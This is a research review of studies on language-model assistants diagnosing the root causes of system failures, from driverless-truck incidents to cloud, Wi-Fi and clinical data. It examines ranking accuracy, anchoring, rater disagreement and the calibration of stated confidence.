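Seegers and colleagues tested their diagnostic workflow on 12 past incidents at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which operates driverless trucks. An investigation there starts with a vehicle recording of several gigabytes and a short ticket that gives an approximate time and sometimes a suspected cause. For each incident, the workflow could read the code as it stood just before the fix, but nothing later.

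The workflow first condenses the recording. It finds the last moment of normal operation and the first error, and then statistical tools and fixed rules pick out unusual signals. A language model turns these into a timeline and a snapshot of every subsystem. Up to five analysts then work in separate sessions, all of them running on Claude Sonnet 5:

- The structured analyst builds a fault tree, which works down from the symptom to the conditions that could have produced it.
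- The creative analyst looks for alternative explanations, for example by comparing where the problem occurred with where it could have occurred but didn't.
- The code analyst traces messages and function calls through the software.
- The regression analyst searches recent code changes and abstains if none looks responsible.
- The seed evaluator checks the suspected cause in the ticket, if there is one. The other four never see it.

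Each analyst must list evidence against its own hypothesis or state that it found none. The workflow merges hypotheses that describe the same mechanism, then ranks them. Seegers and colleagues consider the confidence values of language models poorly calibrated, so analysts don't score their own hypotheses. A separate language model compares the hypotheses on five qualities: how much each one explains, the balance of evidence, how specific the mechanism is, how clearly it differs from the alternatives, and whether it fits the recorded times and positions. A fixed formula combines these five ratings with the number of analysts who proposed the hypothesis. The paper describes the formula in words but doesn't give the weights.

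For comparison, a single agent (a language model that can call tools) worked on the same incidents with the same model, tools and code. The table shows the number of cases, out of 12, in which each system named a location that the engineers changed in their fix.

| Location | Workflow, first hypothesis | Single agent, first hypothesis | Workflow, top three | Single agent, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
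| Module | 9 | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| File | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Function | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The workflow did better in every comparison, but its median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. Seegers and colleagues acknowledge that with only 12 cases, a lead of two could be luck. The single agent's second hypothesis matched the fix in eight cases and its first in only six, so it often failed to rank its best hypothesis first.

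Naming the right file is easier than explaining the failure. Two engineers compared the workflow's top three hypotheses with the known fix. One accepted at least one hypothesis in 9 cases, the other in 4. In three cases the workflow named a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted any of its hypotheses. In one case the fix was spread over 17 files and the workflow named none of them, yet both engineers accepted its first hypothesis.

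### Whether the ranking puts correct causes first

With three hypotheses per case, a correct one often comes first by chance. If k of the three are correct, a random order puts a correct one first with probability k/3, and the expected rank of the first correct one is 4/(k + 1). If only one is correct, the probability is 1/3 and the expected rank is 2.

By the more lenient engineer's ratings, a correct hypothesis came first in 7 of the 9 solved cases, compared with 4.7 expected from random order. The highest-ranked correct hypothesis had a mean rank of 1.22, compared with 1.67 under random order. The random-order averages imply that the engineer accepted one hypothesis in five cases, two in three cases and all three in one case. Given those counts, random order would do at least this well about 8% of the time, so the evidence that the ranking works is only suggestive. By the stricter engineer's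 ratings, a correct hypothesis came first in 2 of the 4 solved cases, which is no better than random order.

Seegers and colleagues also pooled all 36 hypotheses and compared their ranking scores with the engineers' average ratings. The Spearman correlation was 0.02, where 1 means that two orderings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. A ranking can be useful within each case even when the pooled correlation is this low. Suppose the hypotheses for one incident have scores of 90, 80 and 70 and ratings of 3, 2 and 1, while those for another have scores of 60, 50 and 40 and ratings of 5, 4 and 3. Both lists are in the correct order, but the pooled correlation is −0.41.

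The workflow's scores only compare hypotheses for the same incident, so the best of three poor explanations can still score highly. The estimate of 0.02 is imprecise. Even 36 independent hypotheses would give a 95% interval of about −0.31 to 0.35, and these hypotheses come in related groups of three. A weak relationship is therefore possible, but these results don't support reading the score as a probability.

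It is unclear whether the number of analysts who agree is a better basis for confidence. Eight of the nine accepted hypotheses (counting the highest-ranked one in each solved case) came from two or more analysts, but without the same count for rejected hypotheses, this doesn't show that agreement indicates a correct hypothesis. The analysts also share a language model and a timeline, so they can make the same mistake.

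### Locating a fault and naming its type

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* has far more cases, with 48,000 simulated runs on faults planted in two online services. The model receives alerts, can consult a map of the system's components, and must return three hypotheses, each naming a faulty component and the type of fault. The researchers tested six open-weight models with 3 to 104 billion parameters, all much weaker than today's leading assistants. Some runs required an immediate answer, while others let the model investigate with tools or plan its investigation first.

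Qwen 3 (32B) named the full cause most often. The table gives its accuracy in the best setting for each service, with the score for random guessing in brackets.

| | MicroSS, first hypothesis | MicroSS, top three | Online Boutique, first hypothesis | Online Boutique, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 0.36 (0.10) | 0.52 (0.30) | 0.10 (0.02) | 0.24 (0.05) |
| Fault type | 0.42 (0.20) | 0.51 (0.60) | 0.10 (0.07) | 0.25 (0.20) |
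| Both | 0.31 (0.02) | 0.36 (0.06) | 0.035 (0.001) | 0.088 (0.004) |

When the model's first hypothesis named the right component, it also named the right fault type about 86% of the time on MicroSS, which has 5 fault types, but only about 35% of the time on Online Boutique, which has 15. Reporting only component accuracy would hide most of this difference. The top-three score for fault type on MicroSS is below the 60% expected from guessing three different types at random, probably because the model often repeated a type.

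The researchers also removed one kind of alert at a time. Removing traces, which record requests passing between services, often improved accuracy because they were numerous and distracting. Removing metric alerts, which flag measurements more than three standard deviations from their mean, typically lowered accuracy in identifying the component by 7 to 15 percentage points. Removing logs mainly lowered accuracy in identifying the fault type, by up to 13 points. Metric alerts are the closest equivalent to H-LLM's summary statistics, so if data shift is similar, an assistant that sees only summary statistics will be better at finding the affected column than at working out what happened to it.

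Counting Qwen 3's second and third hypotheses on MicroSS raised its accuracy on the full cause only from 0.31 to 0.36. The true cause was usually missing from the list, so a better ranking could not have helped much.

With a stronger assistant, more of the error comes from choosing the wrong cause from the list. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) tested diagnostic systems running Gemini 3.8 Flash on 100 mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults from technical forums. The same model simulated the user who answered the systems' questions, and it also scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100, with partial credit for the right subsystem. The paper's own system, SIA, averaged 79.2 for the cause it chose and 89.2 for the highest-scoring cause on its list. Another method, which explored many lines of reasoning, listed an average of 21 causes per case. It averaged 61.5 for the cause it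 chose and 84.0 for the highest-scoring one. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the simulated user's answers did not always distinguish between the causes.

SIA gives each hypothesis a plausibility weight and updates it after every informative answer. Marozzo and Liò state that these weights are not calibrated probabilities. The updates had little effect on the average score, which fell from 79.2 to 78.5 without them.

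### Anchoring on an early theory

An assistant anchors when it settles on one explanation too soon and neglects the alternatives. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* used GPT-5 to label 16 kinds of reasoning error, including anchoring, in 3,073 of the runs. Runs with anchoring were at least 15 percentage points less likely to include a correct answer, a relative reduction of at least 45%. Three other errors had similarly strong associations: repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a claim after evidence had contradicted it.

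These are only associations. A difficult case could make an assistant stick with its first idea and also make that idea more likely to be wrong, even if sticking with it did no harm. A fairer test presents the same case with and without a misleading theory. Marozzo and Liò did this for ten faults by adding a plausible but wrong guess from the user. SIA's average score fell from 80 to 76, and SIA adopted the wrong guess in two of the ten cases. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but an ordinary assistant might be misled more often, because Marozzo and Liò designed SIA to treat a user's theory as unproven.

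Six of the truck tickets contained a suspected cause, and one shows how this can mislead a diagnosis. A truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the ramp. The person who filed the ticket had seen the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The excess speed had actually switched off the search for ground the truck must not drive on. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed the ticket's theory. In the workflow, the structured analyst found the real cause without having seen that theory, but the formula ranked it third because no other analyst had proposed it.

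Discarding such theories would also be a mistake, because in another incident the seed evaluator produced a hypothesis that no other analyst found and that both engineers gave the top rating. H-LLM's free-text context field carries the same risk and benefit. A note that a new clinic has started to refer younger patients might lead the assistant to attribute the low glucose values to them, while a note about new laboratory software could point it to the change of units.

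Anchoring is one of several common errors. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,000 records of agents investigating faults in a simulated train-ticket service. It examined all the wrong diagnoses one agent framework produced with two language models, 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Qwen 3.5 Plus. A diagnosis could contain several errors.

| Error | Share of Claude's wrong diagnoses | Share of Qwen's wrong diagnoses |
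|---|---|---|
| Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 28% | 35% |
| Trusted the most conspicuous anomaly too much | 42% | 33% |
| Misread what a measurement meant | 86% | 62% |
| Made no comparison with a healthy period | 26% | 52% |

H-LLM's prompt prevents the last error by including statistics from before and after the shift. It does not protect against the second, which is a serious risk when a harmless column has changed more than the faulty one.

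Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent these errors. They gave agents a profile of the available data before the first query, a checklist for the investigation, and a final check of the answer against the evidence. Top-1 accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, language model and test set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. This is better evidence that faulty investigation causes wrong diagnoses than a correlation would be. Because the changes targeted many errors at once, we can't tell how much of the gain came from reducing anchoring.

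### Correct answers on incomplete evidence

An assistant can also name the right cause without establishing it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, measured how often this happens across 754 planted faults. They created each fault in a running cloud system and saved the responses to every supported diagnostic query, so that all agents could investigate the same incident. For each case, they listed the facts that an investigation must establish, allowing for different routes to the same conclusion.

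GPT-5 correctly named both the component and the fault type in 68% of cases on each of the two test systems. The diagnosis was correct but the evidence was incomplete in 33.1% of all cases on one system and 29.4% on the other, or nearly half of the correct diagnoses.

In one such investigation, an agent saw that a product catalogue's response time had risen from about 2 to 4,004 milliseconds and found nothing relevant in the error logs. It concluded that someone had put an artificial delay in the code. There was a three-second pause in the code, but the agent never opened the code to check. The hospital's assistant would do the same if it blamed a change of units without checking whether all the low glucose values came from one laboratory.

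Wang and colleagues inspected 100 correct but incomplete investigations from three models to check whether the evidence requirements were too strict. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message or event without checking its source. In 22, the agent had guessed when the evidence was compatible with other causes. Only 5 had established the cause by a valid route that the researchers had not listed.

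An agent can reasonably stop at a familiar message if that message nearly always has the same cause, but this shortcut fails when no message points to the cause. On the larger test system, GPT-5 was right in 88% of the easy cases and 89% of the medium ones, but in none of the hard ones. The hard faults slowed the system or lost network traffic while every component appeared healthy, and the best of the 11 models solved 29% of them. The hard cases resemble data shift more than the others do, because an agent has to infer the cause mainly from changed measurements.

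An agent can also collect complete evidence and still give the wrong diagnosis, as the small model Qwen3-14B did in 21.7% of cases on the smaller system. The way an agent organizes its work can change how often it has complete evidence without changing its accuracy. When Wang and colleagues ran the same language model in two different agents, both were right in 84% of cases on the smaller system, but one had complete evidence in 68% of cases and the other in 81%.

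Lu and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked agents to reconstruct how a fault had spread from one service to the next. When one of the best agents correctly identified the faulty service, its F1 score was 0.83 for the affected services but only 0.66 for the links between them. Replacing the agent's Qwen model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised top-1 accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%, but the score for links in correct diagnoses barely changed, at 0.67. With Claude, wrong diagnoses took more rounds of queries on average (38) than correct ones (31).

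### How disagreement between raters changes the accuracy

Every accuracy figure for written explanations depends on who judges them. In the truck study, the two engineers and two language models were given the known fix and rated the same hypotheses on the same five-point scale. The table shows how many of the 12 cases each rater counted as solved.

| Rater | First hypothesis correct | One of the top three correct |
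|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 7 | 9 |
| Second engineer | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 9 |

Top-1 accuracy therefore ranges from 17% to 58%, and top-3 accuracy from 33% to 75%, for the same answers. If the workflow had stated a 75% chance that each list contained the true cause, it would have been perfectly calibrated according to the first engineer's ratings but overconfident by 42 percentage points according to the second's.

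With 12 cases, chance alone gives the second engineer's 33% a 95% interval of about 14 to 61%. A larger study would narrow the interval but not remove the difference between the engineers, because a strict rater would still accept fewer answers than a lenient one. The second engineer accepted nothing that the first had rejected and gave ratings 0.47 points lower on average, so much of the disagreement was about how strictly to rate. If a rating of 3, given for the right subsystem but not the defect itself, also counted as correct, both engineers would accept a hypothesis in 8 cases instead of 4.

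Inconsistent ratings can make an assistant appear less able to recognize its own errors than it is. Suppose half of an assistant's diagnoses are right, and it gives high confidence to those and low confidence to the rest. If raters mislabel a random 10% of all diagnoses, the measured AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.90.

Raw agreement between raters can also overstate how reliable their labels are. In *ARGUS* (2026), a study of cloud incidents, two raters gave the same mark to 83.3% of 30 items, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.36. About 85% of the items received the top mark, so two raters assigning top marks at random at that rate would agree about 74% of the time. Kappa is the share of the remaining 26 points that the raters achieved. An expert who reviewed the marks changed nine of them, including four on which both raters had agreed, so agreement does not guarantee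 that a label is correct.

Language models can rate more answers at low cost, but the results depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 and the first engineer counted the same nine truck cases as solved, but they gave the same rating to only 28% of the individual hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 5 had also written the hypotheses, and language models can rate their own work more favorably. GPT-5.6 Terra was closer to the second engineer, with the same verdict in 9 of 12 cases. Top-3 accuracy was 75% using Claude Sonnet 5's ratings and 42% using GPT-5.6 Terra's.

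Narrower questions may reduce the problem. The truck study used a single scale to rate both whether the hypothesis named the defect and whether it explained the mechanism. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), language models and 12 people instead rated 24 explanations of software failures on separate criteria. They agreed well on whether an explanation gave the cause and suggested useful action, and less well on whether it was brief enough.

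But raters still struggle to answer some questions about causes consistently. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), the standard grader and native speakers of 11 languages gave the same verdict on 97.8% of 178 answers to reasoning problems. They agreed much less about whether one kind of failure explained the wrong answers. Raters may therefore agree that the glucose column is at fault and still disagree about whether an assistant has explained why.

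## Direct measurements of stated confidence

No published study appears to have compared an assistant's confidence in the causes of a data-shift failure with the true causes. H-LLM's scores from 1 to 10 would have allowed this comparison, but Rauba and colleagues did not compare them with the faults they had planted. The truck study's scores only rank the hypotheses for a single incident. *DataTrace*, the test of agents that diagnose data pipelines, doesn't score confidence either. The seven proprietary models it tested found the right cause in 48% of cases on average, so a model with that accuracy that always stated 95% confidence would overstate its accuracy by 47 percentage points.

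The existing measurements come from related tasks. The closest is diagnosing network faults, followed by judging a deployed model's predictions on altered inputs, predicting outcomes from tables of patient data, and diagnosing patients from written descriptions.

### Faults in Wi-Fi recordings

In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026) of Cisco asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to explain faulty Wi-Fi connections on real company networks. Their system, PROBE, turns a recording of the messages between a device and the network into text. Claude returns a diagnosis, its reasoning, the numbered messages that support it, and a confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers used 87 recordings. Two experts had reviewed 17 of these, and the study counts each review separately, for a total of 104 cases.

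A recording, like a table of summary statistics, may not contain enough information to identify the cause. One recording stopped partway through the exchange that checks the password. The expert called it inconclusive, but Claude concluded that the password was wrong because the network's next message was missing.

Claude Sonnet's confidence was exactly 0.95 in 71% of cases. Claude Opus 4.1, which combined Sonnet's drafts with the experts' notes to write the reference diagnoses, gave exactly 0.95 in 86%. Sonnet was wrong in 17 of the 104 cases (16.3%), so a constant 0.95 would overstate its accuracy by only about 11 percentage points. More seriously, Sonnet's ratings hardly help an engineer find the 17 errors. Their AUROC for detecting cases that need review was 0.57, barely above chance. With so few errors, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.42 to 0.72, so the ratings could be useless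 or modestly informative.

Henry and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of 0.35 between confidence and correctness. If this correlation and the AUROC of 0.57 used the same yes/no outcome, the correlation would be only about 0.1 at this error rate. The paper doesn't define either outcome, but the correlation probably uses a graded quality score while the AUROC uses a pass mark.

Both results can then be true. Suppose the two worst of ten diagnoses need review. When the diagnoses are ranked by the assistant's confidence, the other eight are in the right order, but the two worst fall in the middle, above four better diagnoses and below the other four. The correlation between confidence and quality is 0.71, but the AUROC for finding the two bad diagnoses is 0.5. The AUROC is the more useful measure for an engineer who wants to know which diagnoses to distrust.

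Neither figure shows directly whether Claude was more confident when it had the right cause. PROBE's main accuracy score measures whether a diagnosis cites the right messages, and Henry and colleagues leave scoring root causes to future work. A wrong diagnosis can therefore get a perfect score. All 104 cases contained a fault, but Claude failed to report one in 22 of them, and in six of those 22 it still got a perfect score for the messages it cited.

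The researchers designed a replacement score that doesn't rely on Claude's own rating. It combines three checks: whether the cited messages exist and support the verdict, whether repeated runs agree, and whether a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, reaches the same conclusion. The new score varied much more, from 0.075 to 0.625, but it did not predict errors either.

| Confidence measure | Source of the diagnosis | Error rate | Correlation with correctness | AUROC |
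|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's own rating | One answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Replacement score | Majority vote among nine answers | 25.0% | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Replacement score | Final diagnosis by Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.0% | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Agreement between runs was misleading because Claude often made the same mistake each time. In three cases, Claude said in all nine answers that nothing was wrong with a connection that had failed. The last row is based on only four errors, too few to test any confidence score.

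Henry and colleagues suggest that a low score marks an ambiguous recording rather than a wrong diagnosis, but they don't compare the score with an independent rating of ambiguity. PROBE automatically accepts a diagnosis that scores 0.70 or above, but no case scored higher than 0.625, so this rule would send every case to a person.

*ARGUS*, which describes a system for cloud incidents, reports a similar problem with stated confidence. The prototype used the model's own score, which was uncalibrated and inconsistent between runs of the same scenario. Its replacement is a label based on the share of successful tool calls and the number of other sources consulted. This label is at least repeatable, but an assistant can call every tool successfully and still misread the results.

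### Unreliable predictions on altered inputs

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, came closer to data shift in one respect, because they altered a deployed model's inputs. The task was easier than naming a cause, since raters only had to say whether each of the model's predictions was reliable and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

The deployed model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. The researchers changed the past consumption figures to be unusual for the season. For weeks in the colder part of the year, they set the most recent figure to about 51 kWh, 20% below the lowest value in the data. For warmer weeks, they set it to about 328 kWh, 20% above the highest. They changed the figures for the six earlier weeks in the same direction, then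 ran the model on the false inputs.

The raters were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for readers without technical training. No people took part. In some conditions, the raters also saw a written explanation of the prediction, generated by one of the same two models.

| Inputs | Explanation shown | Correct verdicts | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 95.0% | 3.98 |
| Normal | Yes | 98.3% | 3.99 |
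| Altered | No | 30.0% | 3.82 |
| Altered | Yes | 15.0% | 3.89 |

Without an explanation, accuracy dropped by 65 percentage points on altered inputs, while confidence hardly changed. Explanations made the raters worse at noticing the false figures because they presented those figures as if they made sense.

On the altered inputs, wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. Lukassen and colleagues measured this with Somers' D, which is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one and −1 if the reverse is true. Somers' D was −0.44 without explanations and −0.37 with them. If the calculation covers all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, these values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.28 and 0.32.

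Every altered case had the same correct verdict, "unreliable", so the negative values show that the raters were more confident when they accepted a prediction than when they questioned it. On normal inputs, where accepting the prediction is correct, the same tendency would make their confidence look informative. Reversing the ratings would therefore help only on shifted data, and an engineer would already need to know whether the data had shifted, which is what the raters were supposed to find out.

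H-LLM's prompt stated that something had gone wrong, but the raters' prompt did not. The raters saw one week's inputs and the model's usual error, but not the normal range of consumption for the season.

### Predictions from clinical tables

Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, used data similar to the hospital example. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, a table of 50 facts about each of 300 hospital patients and asked whether the patient had an acute kidney injury, which five facts were most important, and how confident it was. The study tests whether confidence follows accuracy when a language model reasons from a table, although the model had to identify a patient's outcome rather than the cause of a model's failure.

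The researchers used four prompts. Some included four solved examples, and some included the five facts that most influenced a separate XGBoost classifier trained on 8,000 other patients.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's data only | 49.0% | 0.856 | 0.366 |
| With the second model's five facts | 52.0% | 0.856 | 0.336 |
| With four solved examples | 68.3% | 0.937 | 0.254 |
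| With both | 75.3% | 0.939 | 0.202 |

Calibration error fell from row to row because accuracy rose closer to the stated confidence, which was too high in every row. In the third row, Qwen's confidence had an AUROC of 0.533, so it barely separated right predictions from wrong ones.

Qwen's confidence also did not reflect which patients it was less accurate on. When the second model was very confident, it was right 99.0% of the time, but Qwen was right about only 64.8% of the same patients. When the second model was moderately confident, the two were about equally accurate, at 73.1% and 73.8%. Qwen's mean confidence was 0.94 in both groups. Dasula and colleagues suggest that Qwen does well where general medical knowledge is enough and badly where the answer depends on patterns specific to the data. If they are right, language models may also diagnose data shift poorly, since a shift such as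 a change of units at one laboratory is specific to the data too.

They then trained calibrators to estimate the chance that each of Qwen's predictions was right, using both models' confidence and how far the models disagreed about which facts mattered. The table shows the results for the prompt with four solved examples. The last row is a simple baseline that uses Qwen's overall accuracy as the estimate for every patient.

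| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own rating | 0.254 | 0.533 |
| Logistic regression calibrator | 0.043 | 0.551 |
| XGBoost calibrator | 0.080 | 0.710 |
| Always 0.683 | 0 | 0.5 |

The XGBoost calibrator cut the calibration error from 0.254 to 0.080, but the constant in the last row reduces it to zero. The rise in AUROC from 0.533 to 0.710 matters more because it shows that the calibrator can partly distinguish Qwen's correct predictions from its incorrect ones. The calibrator correctly predicted whether Qwen was right in 77% of cases, compared with 68.3% for always assuming Qwen was right.

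The method depends on a second model that already performs the task well. XGBoost classified 82.3% of the patients correctly, more than Qwen did with any prompt. A hospital diagnosing a failed diabetes model has no equivalent. It would need a classifier trained on many past failures with known causes, and if it had one, it could use that classifier for the diagnosis.

### Evidence that confidence can be informative

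Some studies found much better confidence ratings. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 descriptions of invented patients whose symptoms suggested either Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. The descriptions varied in how strongly they favored one diagnosis, and some contained conflicting evidence or left out important information. Nazzal gave each description to gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, with three differently worded prompts. The model chose a diagnosis and gave the probability that its choice was correct.

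In the 108 trials that had a correct answer, the model was right 93.5% of the time with a mean confidence of 78.4%, so it was mildly underconfident overall. Its confidence was lower when information was missing and higher when the evidence was stronger. The confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.876, far above the 0.57 in the Wi-Fi study.

In the one clear exception, the evidence moderately favored Alzheimer's but some of it pointed to depression, and accuracy dropped to 44.4% while confidence was 72.8%. Missing information had lowered the model's confidence, but conflicting information did not significantly affect it.

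This condition had only nine trials, with three prompts for each of three descriptions. Even if the trials were independent, four right answers out of nine would give a 95% interval of about 19 to 73%, which just includes the stated confidence. The high AUROC is also uncertain, because the model made only seven errors, five of them in this condition.

The model was also overconfident when the evidence was inconclusive, which the calibration figures don't show. In 27 further trials, Nazzal made the evidence inconclusive, so neither diagnosis counted as correct. A confidence of about 50% would have been appropriate, but the model's mean was 68%. An assistant is in the same position when its summary statistics fit two causes equally well. The model did better on a separate yes/no question, answering in all 27 trials that it needed more information. An engineer could ask an assistant that question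 as well as asking for its confidence.

Nazzal repeated the test with four other OpenAI models. GPT-5 had the highest AUROC, at 0.919, but gpt-5-nano had only 0.644, well below the older gpt-4.1-nano. Results for one model may therefore not apply to another. Most of these studies also used models that are now old or small. GPT-5.5 got every answer right with a mean confidence of 78.6%, so it was underconfident by 21 points. Its AUROC is undefined because it made no errors. Measuring whether newer models' confidence identifies their mistakes may therefore require harder cases.

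Underconfidence can also waste effort. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a language model to work out which successive treatments patients had received, and people reviewed some of the results. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.278, and error estimates based on it were too high. Reviewers relying on those estimates would have checked 84% of the patients before the estimated error fell below 5%, although the actual error fell below 5% after about 63% had been checked.

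Confidence ratings can also help predict errors when most of them are the same. In *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), the Chinese model GLM gave its top rating of 5 to 81.4% of questions. It was right on 74.4% of these, but on only 34.8% of the questions it rated 4. If it rated all the remaining questions 4, its AUROC would be about 0.64.

*From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) found a similar pattern in questions about software development. Accuracy rose with stated confidence for every model, although all of them were overconfident. These two studies test factual and technical knowledge, so they are further from diagnosis than the Wi-Fi study is. An assistant may find it easier to recognize that it doesn't know a fact than that a plausible cause is wrong.

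### Confidence and willingness to answer

Stated confidence may reflect a model's willingness to answer more than the correctness of its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested how well the confidence category a model chose predicted whether its answer was right and whether it would abstain. On a set of short factual questions, the AUROCs for Google's Gemma 4 31B were 0.52 for correctness and 0.94 for abstention, and those for the older Gemma 3 27B were 0.56 and 0.74.

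If this holds for diagnosis, a confidence of 0.95 may mainly indicate that the assistant will stand by its answer. High ratings would then be unsurprising, because H-LLM's prompt requires a list of causes and gives no option to abstain.

### Why ratings cluster near the top

Stated confidence also clusters on tasks other than Wi-Fi faults and clinical tables. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and requested a confidence from 0 to 100. One of the seven was Qwen 2.5 7B, the model in the clinical-table study. On average, 91.7% of each model's ratings were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a rating below 50. AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. Cacioli had preregistered the prediction that ratings would cluster heavily.

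Explanations for the clustering include the prompt format, training rewards, and the persuasive effect of evidence written before the rating.

The evidence is strongest for prompt format as the explanation. In the clinical-table study, adding the second model's five facts to the solved examples raised accuracy from 68.3% to 75.3% but left confidence at 0.94. Confidence was 0.86 for the prompts without solved examples. H-LLM's assistant rated all eight columns "extremely confident" under one format and gave each 12.5% under another. In Nazzal's study, however, replacing the letters A and B with the names of the two diagnoses lowered confidence by only about 3 points.

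A different format can also create new problems. Cacioli tried ten verbal categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Most models almost stopped giving top ratings, but with this format five of the seven answered fewer than 5% of the trivia questions correctly. The new instructions apparently disrupted the main task, so the change in ratings is weak evidence about whether verbal categories improve stated confidence.

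Training that rewards only correct answers does not reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Training on people's preferences could raise stated confidence if people prefer answers that sound sure. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) proposes a related cause: language models learn from text how people express confidence, but not how often those people are right. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with argument rather than experiment.

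The available experiments don't isolate the effect of rewards. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that a preference-trained version of Mistral-7B was clearly overconfident. But the paper measured the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, not confidence stated in words or numbers, and it compared the model with recalibrated versions of itself.

A better test would compare the same model's stated confidence before and after such training. This is difficult because a model that has only learned to continue text may not give a confidence rating. Cacioli dropped one planned hypothesis because the base version of Llama 3 did not state its confidence.

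H-LLM's assistant writes a sentence supporting each hypothesis before scoring that hypothesis. Writing a fluent argument first may raise the assistant's confidence, even if the argument adds no new information.

Lukassen and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving raters no explanation, the correct explanation, or one written for a different week, and asking them to estimate the size of the electricity model's error.

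| Explanation | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Correct week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The correct explanation significantly raised confidence but not accuracy. The explanation for the wrong week raised confidence by nearly as much, but this increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). Accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, which suggests that the presence of an explanation mattered more than its content.

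In a related experiment, adding a table of each input's contribution and the model's past error also raised mean confidence, from 3.33 to 3.81, without a significant gain in accuracy. Adding a written explanation to the table raised mean confidence only to 3.92, which was not a significant further increase. A longer table of summary statistics might therefore make an assistant more confident whether or not the extra numbers help it identify the cause.

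However, longer reasoning went with lower confidence in Cacioli's study of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to reason before answering. The correlation was −0.36 after adjusting for question difficulty. Writing out the problem may sometimes reveal reasons for doubt, whereas H-LLM's instruction to support a hypothesis produces only arguments in its favor. To separate these effects, an experimenter could have the same model rate the same hypotheses before writing any evidence, after writing evidence for them, and after writing evidence against them.

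## Experiments on obtaining better confidence estimates

If an assistant rates nearly every diagnosis 9 out of 10, an engineer can still use the rating, provided somebody has recorded which past diagnoses were right. The engineer replaces the 9 with the success rate of past diagnoses rated 9. This correction takes little work, but it adds no information about the case at hand. Four other methods are meant to add some: judging the evidence before the answer, repeating the question, learning from detailed records, and training the assistant with a different reward. Researchers have tested them on software incidents, medical cases and general questions, so the evidence for data shift is indirect.

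### Correcting ratings with past results

*Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) defines histogram binning, which groups past answers by confidence and replaces each confidence with the share of correct answers in its group. Suppose an assistant gave its first hypothesis a confidence of 9 in each of 30 past failures, and engineers later confirmed 12 of those hypotheses. The next time the assistant gives its first hypothesis a 9, the corrected confidence is 12/30, or 40%.

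With 30 cases, the 95% interval around an observed accuracy of 40% runs from about 25% to 58%. Narrowing it to 5 points either side would take about 370 cases, and few hospitals will ever see that many failures. Estimates are even less reliable for ratings the assistant rarely gives. If it gave a 6 only twice and was right both times, histogram binning would convert every future 6 to 100% confidence.

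Platt scaling avoids such jumps by fitting a smooth two-parameter curve to all the ratings. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted several corrections to half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. For the small model Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Platt scaling cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.176 to 0.026, while histogram binning raised it to 0.232.

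The record also has to label past diagnoses accurately. Automatic scoring may count an answer as a success when it describes the symptom well but gets the cause wrong, the problem noted in *CloudIR-Bench*. If three of the hospital's 12 successes were errors of this kind, the true success rate would be 30%.

Even a perfect record can't separate cases that received the same rating. Suppose the 30 failures were of two kinds:

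| Kind of failure | Cases rated 9 | Correct diagnoses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of units | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Outcome shift | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| All | 30 | 12 | 40% |

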